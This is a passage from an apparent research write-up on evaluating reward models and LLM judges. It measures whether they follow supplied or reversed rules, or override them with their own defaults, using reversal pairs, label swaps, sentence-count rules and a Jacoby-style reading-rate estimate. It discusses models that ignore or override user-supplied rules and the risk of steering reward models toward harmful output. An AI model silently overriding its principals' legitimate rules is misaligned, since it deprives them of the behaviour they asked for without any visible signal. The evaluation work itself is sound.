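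The verdicts that did change look much like what two unrelated verdicts would produce. For the Gemma responses, the judge passed 133 of 1,000 under one version of the rubric and 51 under the other. If the two verdicts on each response were independent, about 7 responses would have passed under both ($0.133 \times 0.051 \times 1{,}000$), and 8 did. For the LLaMA responses, the expected number is 29 and the observed number is 31. A judge that applied both versions correctly would almost never pass the same response under both. The counts could also result from a default that makes verdicts alike and a rubric that makes them differ cancelling out. Random sampling may have contributed to the changes, since the study's decoding settings include a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's output vary from run to run.

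In the other experiment, the judge evaluated two responses for each rubric, one written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. It judged both correctly in 186 of 493 pairs, or 37.7%. It passed both in 107 pairs, failed both in 112, and in 88 it failed the satisfying response and passed the violating one. Overall, it passed about 59% of the responses written to satisfy the rubric and 40% of those written to violate it.

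This judge was right about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A default preference can't easily explain such low accuracy, because sound medical defaults and the rubrics should usually favour the same response. Either the judge was bad at recognising whether a response met a medical requirement, or the responses didn't differ as intended.

In the formula, that puts $a$ at about 0.6, which limits what the reversed rubrics can show. A judge that reads every rubric, is 60% accurate and makes independent errors would get both verdicts right on only 36% of reversed pairs ($0.6^2$). It would get both wrong on another 16%, so its verdict would change on 52% of pairs in total. The measured 16.8% and 32.2% are lower, so random errors alone don't explain them, and the many fails may have several causes. But an evaluator who expected close to 100% and attributed the whole shortfall to the judge's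 defaults would greatly overestimate their effect.

The original rubric is best tested before the reversed one. If a judge can't tell a satisfying response from a violating one under the original rubric, its behaviour under the reversed rubric is weak evidence of whether it read the reversal.

### Swapping the labels in a user's history

An evaluator can invert a rule conveyed by example comparisons without writing new text, by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected". When Wang and colleagues did this with histories of four comparisons, only 14.05% of the initially correct verdicts changed on average, although the history had raised one model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%.

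Wang and colleagues checked whether swapping the labels should change the verdict, using the simulated users with known preferences in each dataset. After a swap, they found every user consistent with the altered history and kept the item only if there was at least one such user and all of them preferred the other response. This check is worth copying, because four comparisons with swapped labels don't always imply the opposite verdict on a fifth.

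The altered history also describes a normal user. In the dataset behind the rise from 48% to 97%, one type of user cares about helpfulness and the other about honesty. Neither value is objectionable, so a refusal to adopt bad values can't explain why the models kept their verdicts.

A better explanation is that the 97% had little to do with preferences. On test prompts it hadn't trained on, the same model was right 53.3% of the time with the history, compared with 49.9% for a model trained without histories. If the history adds three or four points on new prompts, few correct verdicts can depend on its labels, so few should change when the labels do. The models were also very small, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so the 14% isn't a good estimate for larger ones.

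Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues added an instruction that explained what "chosen" and "rejected" meant and warned against relying on the order of the responses. The flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset and fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

They then built a model in which the direction of each preference has a guaranteed effect. Before scoring, the model adjusts a small part of its own weights for each comparison in the history:

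$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, v\,(k_i^{+} - k_i^{-})^{\top}$$

Here $k_i^{+}$ and $k_i^{-}$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, $v$ is a direction associated with higher reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Swapping the labels swaps $k_i^{+}$ and $k_i^{-}$, so the adjustment changes sign but keeps its size. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a single layer of this kind, swapping every label also reverses the effect of the history on the score difference between two new responses.

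The model's average flip rate was 77.8%, and the theorem suggests why it wasn't 100%. If the default difference between two responses is larger than the effect of the history, the verdict stays the same even when that effect reverses completely. The experiment didn't swap every label in every history, and the full model has more layers, so the theorem can't account for the exact share of unchanged verdicts, about 22%. But it shows that a verdict can stay the same even if the model responds to every label.

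### Flipping some of the examples

An evaluator can also reverse part of the evidence and measure how much the verdicts change with it. Hong and colleagues did this with their Bayesian reward model, which represents each preference as a probability together with a measure of confidence. They flipped the labels on a share $f$ of example comparisons from a safety dataset, varying $f$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The test pairs came from a separate collection of human-written moral dilemmas. For each $f$, they recorded $\hat{p}(f)$, the share of test pairs on which the model followed the flipped preference.

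The ideal they chose is $\hat{p}(f) = f$, so that flipping 30% of the examples should flip 30% of the verdicts. Their error measure is the average distance from that line:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{f} \left|\hat{p}(f) - f\right|$$

The model's error fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64. A language model of the same size, prompted as a judge with the same examples, did worse at every number of examples tested.

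For comparison, a model that ignored the examples and followed the flipped preference 10% of the time throughout would have an error of about 0.42. A model that applied the majority preference in the examples to every pair would have an error of 0.18. This second model would arguably interpret the examples better. If seven out of ten examples favour the safer response, the most likely explanation is that the user wants safe responses and three examples are mislabelled, so following the minority preference on 30% of new pairs would serve that user poorly. Whether the straight line is the right target depends on whether the mixture represents mistakes or a population with divided views.

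The curve is useful whichever target the evaluator prefers, because different failures produce different shapes. A model that ignores the examples produces a flat line, one that follows the majority produces a sudden rise at $f = 0.5$, and one with a strong default that enough evidence can overcome produces a later rise. Testing only $f = 0$ and $f = 1$ would not distinguish the last two.

In a separate test on two safety and helpfulness benchmarks, Hong and colleagues reversed all the labels, so that the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest response. The model's accuracy on the reversed labels rose with the number of examples and peaked at 89%. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of a reward model following preferences that oppose common norms.

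The model's weak default preferences probably helped it follow rules that oppose common norms. Hong and colleagues started from base models that had not yet been trained as assistants, to avoid inheriting the preferences that training instills. The model scored 60.5% on RM-Bench with one example in its context and needed 64 examples to reach 70.8%. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with none. A developer who compared the two on ordinary labels would see almost no benefit from the examples, even though they can reverse the model's preferences.

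The training objective seems to matter too. It includes a penalty that keeps the model from becoming certain by pulling each predicted probability toward one half. In the simplest version of the formula, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the best prediction for a response that always wins is $11/12$, or about 0.92. On a safety dataset with 32 examples in the context, removing the penalty raised the error from 0.10 to 0.25, possibly because contrary examples can overturn less extreme scores more easily.

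### Did the model read the rule and override it?

The main objection to norm-opposing tests is that a model may interpret the rule correctly but not apply it because a stronger commitment overrides it. The model then scores as low as one that never read the rule, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that it was inattentive.

Developers sometimes want a reward model to keep following common norms when a supplied rule opposes them. If someone supplies a rule that rewards detailed instructions for poisoning a neighbour, it is useful for the model to keep preferring the refusal. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that people could steer their model toward harmful behaviour in this way. They recommend protections that are mostly outside the reward model: restricting access to unsafe examples, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters active whatever preferences the model has inferred.

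The objection is much weaker for rules that favor rudeness, padding or needless refusals. A team training a filter to detect needless refusals, for example, might need hundreds of them and would use such a rule to choose the best examples. If the reward model overrides the rule, it gives high scores to helpful answers instead. This makes nobody safer, and the team can't tell from the scores that anything went wrong.

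Comparing harmless and harmful inversions is therefore a first step toward telling the two explanations apart. A model that follows the rules about rudeness and padding but resists the rule about poison is probably overriding rules selectively. If a model fails on all of them, the evaluator can't yet say why, because either a general preference for good behaviour or a failure to read the rules would produce that result.

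The evaluator next tests whether the model can detect the feature. In one call, the evaluator asks which of the two replies is ruder, without mentioning preference. In a separate call, the evaluator gives the model the rule "Prefer the ruder reply" and records its verdict. Both calls use the same pairs in both orders. The calls must be separate because identifying the ruder reply first may make the rule easier to apply than it would be in normal use. The results below are invented.

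| Model | Identifies the ruder reply | Prefers the ruder reply under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 97% | 94% |
| Model 2 | 96% | 8% |
| Model 3 | 58% | 45% |

Model 1 follows the rule. Model 2 can identify the ruder reply but still chooses the polite one, so poor detection doesn't explain its choices. It either overrode the rule or failed to read it. Model 3 can barely tell which reply is ruder, so its 45% result doesn't show whether it read the rule.

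To narrow this down, the evaluator can ask a third question, showing Model 2 the rule and both replies and asking which reply the rule favours rather than asking for a verdict. If the model picks the ruder reply but scores the polite one higher in its usual format, it can interpret the rule correctly, which suggests that something else decided the score. This doesn't prove override, since a model can interpret a rule correctly when asked about it directly and still fail to apply it while scoring. If the model picks the polite reply, it misread the rule, perhaps as a more ordinary one.

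Many reward models output only a number and can't answer questions, so the evaluator can instead look at how the rule changes the scores. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the ruder reply minus that of the polite one. If $\Delta$ is $-3.0$ with no rule, $-2.9$ with an unrelated rule and $-0.8$ with the rule about rudeness, the rule had a large effect, but the model still scores the polite reply higher. If $\Delta$ stays near $-3.0$ in all three cases, that suggests the rule had no effect, at least when the evaluator knows from other pairs that the model's scores reflect rudeness.

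When a rule asks for bad examples, the run without a rule already serves as the detection test, because the model must recognise the better answer to choose the worse one. Llama 3 Instruct (8B) agreed with 88% of the labels on Preference Bench without a rule, so it could usually tell which answer was worse. It also followed most of the criteria on the ambiguous pairs, so general inattention is unlikely to explain its 86.5% under the negative criterion. Override is still a possible explanation, as is the influence of the phrase "reasonable human evaluator" in the prompt. An evaluator could distinguish between the two by deleting that phrase, running the pairs again, and asking the model which answer the criterion favours.

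## Building arbitrary rules with checkable answers

When a model keeps choosing polite replies under a rule that asks for rude ones, the evaluator has to find out whether the model misread the rule or overrode it. A rule such as "Prefer the response with an even number of sentences" mostly avoids this problem. Developers don't train models to avoid even sentence counts, so the model is unlikely to override the rule. Common norms favour neither verdict, so $q$ should be near 0.5. A short program can also count the sentences, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

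### Labels from a program

Language models labelled the pairs in RABench and the five user profiles of Pitis and colleagues. If a labelling model uses its own defaults when a rule is hard to apply, its wrong labels will tend to match the defaults of the model under test, which raises $q$. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that made this kind of mistake by rewarding an answer for being in English, like the user's prompt, and disregarding what the rubric specified. If that judge had labelled a test, a model could have earned credit by ignoring the rubric.

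People make mistakes too. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on 842 instructions, also measured human performance and found an average F1 score of 0.923 for constraints that a response followed, but only 0.744 for constraints it broke.

According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), programmatic checks make evaluation scalable and reproducible. In a test of rule-following, a program's lack of a default preference matters more, but the program can still be wrong. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested automatically generated checking code on response pairs from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), where one response meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one. The code picked the right response in only 60.6% of the pairs that differed in length, format or keywords. Peng and colleagues found almost no errors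 when they inspected the simple scripts for their own training data by hand. An evaluator should therefore write one program per rule and try it on awkward cases before trusting its labels.

### Editing the responses

The rule must be detailed enough that the model and the program count sentences the same way: "Prefer the response with an even number of sentences, whatever its quality. A sentence ends at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark." The program counts those marks. The evaluator keeps abbreviations, decimals and bullet points out of the responses, because the full stop in "Dr. Lee" would change the count.

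Next, the evaluator needs versions of a response that differ in the feature and as little else as possible. This is difficult when a language model does the editing. Ghate and colleagues told theirs to preserve every idea while making one version verbose and the other concise, but they also told it to "Include more examples and supporting details" in the verbose version, which may therefore be more informative as well as longer. When the feature is sentence count, the evaluator can make a much smaller edit by replacing a full stop with a semicolon.

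Here are four invented responses to the prompt "How do I keep cut flowers fresh?"

| | Even (2 sentences) | Odd (3 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | "Trim the stems at an angle; change the water every two days. Keep the vase out of direct sun." | "Trim the stems at an angle. Change the water every two days. Keep the vase out of direct sun." |
| Unhelpful | "Flowers are lovely in any room; many people enjoy them at home. Some kinds last much longer than others." | "Flowers are lovely in any room. Many people enjoy them at home. Some kinds last much longer than others." |

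All four have 19 words. But the even response also has the semicolon and fewer sentences, so a model could pass by preferring semicolons or fewer sentences. In half the items, the even response should have four sentences and the odd response three. Each shortcut then gives the right answer only half the time.

### Crossing the rule with quality

Comparing each even response with each odd one gives four comparisons per prompt, arranged in a two-by-two grid by the quality of each response. The even response is always correct. The table shows what different models would score in each cell, using the accuracy formula and assumed values of $q$.

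| Even response | Odd response | $q$ | Never reads the rule | Reads it a quarter of the time, $a = 0.9$ | Always reads it, $a = 0.6$ | Always reads it, $a = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Unhelpful | 0.95 | 95% | 94% | 60% | 90% |
| Useful | Useful | 0.50 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Unhelpful | Unhelpful | 0.50 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Unhelpful | Useful | 0.05 | 5% | 26% | 60% | 90% |
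| Average | | 0.50 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 90% |

The top cell alone is a norm-coincident test, and the model that never reads the rule gets its best score there. Two of the other models both average 60%, although one usually ignores the rule and the other always follows it but often miscounts. The individual cells distinguish them. Writing $A_1$ and $q_1$ for the top cell and $A_4$ and $q_4$ for the bottom one, and subtracting one accuracy formula from the other, gives

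$$A_1 - A_4 = (1-r)(q_1 - q_4), \qquad r = 1 - \frac{A_1 - A_4}{q_1 - q_4}$$

The term with $a$ cancels, so the evaluator can estimate the reading rate without knowing how accurately the model counts. For the model that reads a quarter of the time, the unrounded difference is 67.5 points. Dividing by 90 gives 0.75, so $r$ is 0.25.

This works only if $a$ is about the same in both cells and each verdict follows either the rule or the default. A reward model might instead add a small bonus for an even count to its usual score. It could then get the first three cells entirely right and the last entirely wrong. No value of $r$ produces that pattern, so seeing it would suggest that the rule affected the scores but a large difference in quality outweighed it.

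### Checking for giveaways

Before using the pairs, the evaluator runs them without the rule. With 400 comparisons, the measured $q$ should be within about five points of 0.5, and the top and bottom cells should add up to about 1. If those cells are 0.95 and 0.12, the model slightly favours the even versions for some other reason, perhaps their rhythm or punctuation.

Adding the opposite rule, "Prefer the response with an odd number of sentences", makes each comparison a reversal pair, so a model that ignores both rules scores 50%. As in any reversal test, showing the two responses in both orders under each rule controls for position bias.

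The prompt template can reveal the answer too, for example if the edited response always has a different heading. Bagaria and colleagues' rubric-only classifiers, some of which use only word frequencies, offer a way to check for this with little compute. An evaluator can train one classifier on the rule and template without the responses, and another on the responses without the rule. If the test includes both the even and odd rules, neither classifier should score above 50%. The evaluator should keep all versions of an item together, in either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier can't rely on having seen the item in training.

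### Scale reversal and the repeat run

A carefully balanced test can still be misread if the model's verdicts vary from run to run. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* shows how much this matters with an experiment that reversed the scale from "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent" for seven judges on five benchmarks.

On a five-point scale, the paper converts a reversed score $s$ back to $6 - s$. Flip agreement is the share of responses whose converted score equals the original score. Repeat agreement, which the paper calls floor agreement, is the share with the same score when the judge runs twice with the original scale. The deficit is the difference:

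$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

A positive deficit means that reversing the scale changed more scores than simply running the judge again. The results for six of the judges on SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 summaries, are:

| Judge | Flip agreement | Repeat agreement | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.027 |
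| gpt-5-mini | 0.755 | 0.796 | 0.042 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.077 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.901 | 0.249 |

(Some deficits differ from the subtraction by 0.001 because of rounding.)

gpt-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B have almost the same flip agreement, but gpt-5.4 would have changed about 14% of its scores on an identical rerun, compared with only 2% for Gemma-4-31B. Most of Gemma-4-31B's disagreement therefore comes from the reversal, and its deficit is four times as large as gpt-5.4's.

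The deficit makes noisy judges look slightly better than they are, because a reversal can't disrupt agreement that wasn't there. If the reversal replaces some of a judge's scores with unrelated ones, and unrelated scores match 30% of the time, the deficits imply that it replaced about 25% of Gemma-4-31B's scores and 7% of gpt-5.4's, which is still more than a threefold difference.

Across seven judges and five benchmarks, 34 of the 35 deficits were positive, and 30 exceeded the paper's tolerance of 0.02. Repeat agreement ranged from 0.643 to 0.977, even though the judges ran at temperature 0, which is meant to minimise random variation. Because judges might be less consistent on an unfamiliar scale, the paper ran gpt-4o-mini twice with the reversed scale on part of SummEval. Those two runs agreed on 86.6% of scores, compared with 90.2% for two runs on the ordinary scale and 65.0% between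 the two scales. Extra noise on the reversed scale therefore explains little of the gap.

A small deficit suggests that a judge paid attention to which end of the scale was good, but it doesn't show that the judge read the criterion. A judge told to score coherence could score general quality instead and still reach perfect flip agreement, for example by giving a response 4 on the ordinary scale and 2 on the reversed one. A large deficit doesn't prove that the judge misread the criterion, either. The reversed scale also isn't fully arbitrary, since it opposes the convention that higher is better. Anyone copying the method also has to reverse the rest of the prompt, because the ordinary version tells the judge to reserve 5 for responses with hardly any flaws, which would contradict a reversed scale.

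The same baseline works for the sentence rule. If 12% of verdicts change when the evaluator reruns the even rule, and 60% change when the odd rule replaces it, switching rules accounts for roughly 48 percentage points of the change.

### Earlier tests with arbitrary labels

By 2023, researchers were testing ordinary language models with reversed and meaningless labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues gave models examples of classification tasks, such as movie reviews marked positive or negative. In one version they reversed all the example labels but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples should have scored low. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every one of its original answers would have lowered accuracy to 9.7%, so the actual drop was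 about 84% of the drop from full reversal. The accuracy of small models barely changed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which favour neither answer. Instruction tuning improved performance on these labels, and the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the untuned PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. But the tuning made the models worse at following reversed labels, which opposed what they had learned. When scored against the original labels, the untuned PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned models' accuracy never fell clearly below 50%.

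Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, got a similar result with written instructions instead of examples. They told models to output specified words for each class in nine datasets. For neutral words, they used "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative, then swapped the two so that a preference for either word couldn't raise the average. GPT-4 did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones, but 15.7 points worse with words used against their usual meaning. When they swapped the class names themselves, GPT-4 performed close to chance. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied the method to models that take images.

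These results are a reason to keep the norm-opposing tests. A model that handles "foo" and "bar" may still fail when the instruction opposes its defaults.

Programmatic checking became popular with *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced IFEval. In IFEval, a program checks whether a model's own answer obeys instructions on things like length, keywords and format. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) does something similar for instructions that conflict with training conventions. It notes that no earlier work had focused on such instructions, although Li and colleagues' work with swapped labels comes close.

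### Reward models and checkable constraints

The closest thing to a test of this kind for reward models is one part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). This part adds a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", to each of 160 user prompts, and a program checks whether responses satisfy it. Each item has one response that does and three that don't, so a model choosing at random would score 25%.

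Malik and colleagues took all four responses from the same language model to keep their quality similar, because it wasn't clear whether a poor response that satisfied the constraint should beat a good one that didn't. They also dropped constraints that badly damaged the writing, such as one that made each word start with the next letter of the alphabet. In a conditioned test, the rule can specify whether satisfying the constraint matters more than quality, which is why the sentence rule includes the words "whatever its quality".

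Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest among the benchmark's leading models, at 66.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 41.9%. With 160 items, each figure has a margin of error of seven or eight points. One reward model, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 35.0% on these constraints but 91.3% on separating good answers from off-topic ones. Newer models may do better, but the contrast shows that a high score on ordinary quality is weak evidence of how well a model handles unusual constraints.

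If $q$ is 0.25 and a model that follows the constraint never errs, a score of 66.3% implies a reading rate of about 0.55, and 35.0% implies about 0.13. Real models do err, so the reading rates could be higher. Most of these models also take no separate configuration, so the constraint is in the user's prompt. A conditioned model might treat a rule differently when it is in a separate configuration.

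### When counting is the hard part

A low score on the sentence rule may mean only that the model can't count. In *TASE* (2025), average accuracy at counting the units in a sentence was above 60% for sentences under 10 words and below 20% for those over 75. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested three small models and found that their estimates, including sentence counts, got worse as texts grew. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models scored close to a 33% random baseline at counting letters, and some answered "1" almost every time.

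Peng and colleagues saw the same weakness in judges. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was right on 48.1% of pairs that differed in style or content but only 31.5% of those that differed in length, format or keywords. These scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because a judge got no credit for passing or failing both responses, so they reflect trouble telling the responses apart more than a preference for the wrong one. The judge did worst on keywords and length, and Peng and colleagues suspect that it has trouble counting.

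Counting is easier when responses are short and the model can reason step by step. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) cites work in which combining step-by-step reasoning with splitting text into single characters raised letter-counting accuracy from under 10% to between 90% and 98%. A reward model that outputs only a score can't write out its count, so a rule about the first letter or the last punctuation mark may work better.

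As with the ruder reply, a separate call can ask the model which response has the feature. *ChEF* (2023), an evaluation framework for models that take images, relabels the options in a question and compares the model's new answer with its original one, whether or not the original was correct. The evaluator can score the sentence rule in a similar way, by checking whether the model prefers the response it identified as even. A model that miscounts the same way both times would still get credit for following the rule.

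### When an odd rule attracts attention

These tests could instead be too easy. A request for an even number of sentences might strongly affect a model's scores because it is so unusual, while "Prefer clear answers" has little effect. A high test result would then overstate how well the model applies ordinary rules.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the type of criterion matters. On SummEval, six of the seven judges in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* had their smallest deficit on consistency, which a judge can check against the source text, and their largest on coherence or relevance. The seventh, gpt-5.4, had its largest deficit on consistency. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that judges are steadier when they have something external to check. If so, a rule about sentence counts has the same advantage, because the model can check the count directly.

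Unusual rules also stop being a novel test once developers train models on them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which supplied the constraints for Malik and colleagues, found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and performed poorly on new ones. An evaluator therefore needs new types of rule, not just variants that change "even" to "odd". The paper also acknowledges that its constraints can seem "unnatural or contrived".

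Publishers' house styles are a good source of more natural rules. Many contain something like "Prefer the response that writes numbers as words," which requires no counting. A program can check this rule with a word list. Models may favor one form, so the evaluator still has to measure $q$ and include the opposite rule.

To measure how much attention an odd rule attracts, the evaluator can test it alone and then as the seventh line of a style guide whose other lines both responses satisfy equally. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 65%, a loss of 25 of the 40 points above chance. Either the rule no longer stands out, or the longer text makes any rule harder to find. To help tell which, the evaluator can put an ordinary rule from a reversal pair in the same position. If length is the cause, accuracy on the ordinary rule should fall by a similar amount.

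## Scoring the tests and deciding what a result shows

Subtracting one cell's accuracy from another's in the grid of even and odd sentence counts canceled $a$, the accuracy when the model follows the rule, and left the reading rate $r$. The same subtraction works between two sets of rules, so an evaluator can estimate $r$ from the difference in accuracy between an ordinary test and a norm-opposing one.

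### Estimating the reading rate from two sets of rules

Let set 1 contain norm-coincident rules and set 2 norm-conflicting ones. If $r$ and $a$ are the same in both sets, the accuracy formula gives

$$A_1 = r\,a + (1-r)\,q_1, \qquad A_2 = r\,a + (1-r)\,q_2$$

and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$r = 1 - \frac{A_1 - A_2}{q_1 - q_2}$$

The numerator is the actual difference between the model's two scores. The denominator is what that difference would be if the model never read a rule. If the numerator is 30 points and the denominator is 90, $r$ is two thirds.

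The psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced a similar subtraction in 1991 under the name process dissociation. He wanted to separate deliberate recollection from familiarity, since both can lead a person to the same answer. In a common version of the experiment, people study a list of words and later complete word beginnings. In the inclusion condition they try to use the studied words, and in the exclusion condition they try to avoid them. Recollection and familiarity both produce studied words under inclusion. Under exclusion, a person who recollects a word avoids it, so studied words appear only when familiarity works alone. If $R$ is the probability of recollection and $F$ that of familiarity, the studied words appear at rates of

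$$R + (1-R)F \;\text{ under inclusion}, \qquad (1-R)F \;\text{ under exclusion}$$

and the difference is $R$.

A norm-coincident rule resembles Jacoby's inclusion condition, because reading the rule and following the default lead to the same verdict, while a norm-conflicting rule resembles his exclusion condition. If a model never errs when it follows a rule, and $q_2 = 1 - q_1$, the estimate reduces to Jacoby's subtraction, $r = A_1 + A_2 - 1$. Reward models do err when following rules, and this shorter formula counts those errors as failures to read. The longer formula avoids this problem by using $q$, which the evaluator can measure by running the same model without a rule.

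Psychologists have disputed Jacoby's assumptions, including the assumption that recollection is equally likely in both conditions. The version for reward models similarly requires reading to be equally likely in both conditions, and this assumption can fail badly.

### The estimate on published scores

Pitis and colleagues published all the scores that the formula needs for Preference Bench. Without a criterion, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 85.4% of the labels, so $q_1$ is 0.854. The request for bad examples requires the opposite of every label, so $q_2$ is 0.146. With the ordinary criteria the model scored 0.860, which is $A_1$. With the request for bad examples it still agreed with 30.9% of the original labels, so it gave the required verdict on the other 69.1%, which is $A_2$. Then

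$$r = 1 - \frac{0.860 - 0.691}{0.854 - 0.146} = 1 - \frac{0.169}{0.708} \approx 0.76$$

The last two columns below are calculations from the published scores, not results that Pitis and colleagues reported. The value of $a$ comes from putting $r$ back into the accuracy formula.

| Model (2024 or earlier) | $q_1$ | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | Estimated $r$ | Implied $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.199 | −0.02 | – |
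| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.135 | 0.00 | – |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.224 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.289 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 0.894 | 0.915 | 0.495 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.533 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.692 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 0.913 | 0.919 | 0.707 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
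| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.854 | 0.860 | 0.691 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

With the ordinary criteria alone, no model gained or lost more than about two points. The estimates of $r$ range from zero to about three quarters.

For Llama 3 Instruct (8B), the implied $a$ is 4.7, but an accuracy can't exceed 1. The ordinary criteria raised this model's score by 1.5 points, and a model that reads 0.4% of its rules can't gain that much by reading them. So either chance produced the gain or the model reads ordinary criteria more often than it follows the request for bad examples. Its score of 0.850 on the ambiguous pairs is strong evidence for the second explanation. Because $q$ is 0.5 there and $a$ is at most 1, $r$ must be at least $(0.850-0.5)/0.5$, or 0.70. The same calculation gives at least 0.60 for Prometheus-2, compared with 0.26 in the table, and at least 0.80 for GPT-4 Turbo.

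A model therefore doesn't have one reading rate for all rules, and the estimates in the table mostly describe the norm-conflicting set. When $q_1$ is close to $a$, $A_1$ stays near $q_1$ however often the model reads the ordinary rules. Suppose a model reads every ordinary rule but only 30% of the inverted ones, with $a = q_1 = 0.95$ and $q_2 = 0.05$. It scores 95% on the ordinary rules and 32% on the inverted ones, and the formula gives an $r$ of 0.30. An evaluator who reports 0.26 for Prometheus-2 should call it the reading rate for that request for bad examples.

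### When the assumptions fail

If the model applies one set of rules less accurately than the other, the estimate $\hat r$ differs from the true rate:

$$\hat r = r\left(1 - \frac{a_1 - a_2}{q_1 - q_2}\right)$$

A model that reads every rule, but is 95% accurate on ordinary rules and 75% accurate on inverted ones, gets an estimate of only 0.78 for how often it reads the rule. The shortfall comes from the model's difficulty in applying inverted rules, though it looks like a failure to read them. Using the same features in both sets, with politeness rewarded in one and rudeness in the other, keeps the two accuracies closer.

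The formula also assumes that adding the rule's text doesn't alter the default. Suppose a model never follows the inverted rule, but the rule's strange wording makes half of the model's verdicts 50/50 guesses. With $q_1 = 0.95$, accuracy on the inverted set rises from 5% to 27.5%, and the formula gives $r = 0.25$, almost exactly the figure for Prometheus-2.

An unrelated rule in the same tone gives a better value for $q_2$. The closest published case is the nonsense criterion, under which Prometheus-2 disagreed with 12.4% of the labels. Using 0.124 for $q_2$ instead of 0.050 lowers the estimate for Prometheus-2 from 0.26 to 0.20. This may overcorrect, because a model that follows the nonsense criterion also agrees with fewer labels. But it suggests that scrambled verdicts explain only part of the 0.26.

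Pitis and colleagues also do not specify, in the main text or the appendix, whether the request for bad examples replaced the criterion that each Preference Bench pair already had or was added to it. They write that they "augment" the prompts with the request, but their templates have a single slot for criteria. The calculation stands if the request replaced the criterion. If the request was added, the model received two rules that could seem to contradict each other. A model that followed the original criterion and disregarded the request would then look as if it had used its default, and $r$ would be too low.

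Chatbot Arena is a useful check because its comparisons have no original criterion. On this dataset, the request moved Llama 3 Instruct (8B) only 6% of the way from its no-rule score to a complete reversal, compared with 21% for Prometheus-2 and 74% for GPT-4 Turbo. On Preference Bench, the shares are 2%, 27% and 77%. The order of the three models and the near-zero figure for the 8B Llama therefore don't depend on how Pitis and colleagues filled the slot.

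### Accuracy, flip rate and both-correct rate

Pooled accuracy is the share of correct verdicts across the whole test, and it depends on the mix of rules. If nine tenths of the pairs have $q = 0.95$ and the rest have $q = 0.05$, a model that ignores the rules scores 86%, the same as a model that applies every rule correctly 86% of the time.

Reversal pairs fix the mix at half and half, but accuracy still combines different behaviours. Let $b$ be the share of reversal pairs with both verdicts right and $w$ the share with both wrong. On the remainder, the model gives the same verdict under both rules and gets one of the two right. Then

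$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + b - w}{2}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = b + w, \qquad \text{both-correct rate} = b$$

| What the model does | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy | Flip rate | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both rules | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks at random | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the rules on half the pairs and inverts them on the rest | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
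| Always follows the rules, with 90% accuracy and independent errors | 81% | 18% | 1% | 90% | 82% | 81% |

The first three models have the same accuracy. The third is clearly responding to the rules, perhaps treating the wrong end of a scale as good, but only its flip rate shows this. The flip rate also counts changes in the wrong direction. The both-correct rate excludes those changes, but a model that picks at random still scores 25% on it, while one that consistently ignores the rules scores 0%. It also counts ordinary errors about twice as heavily, so a model that follows the rules with 90% accuracy should score 81%.

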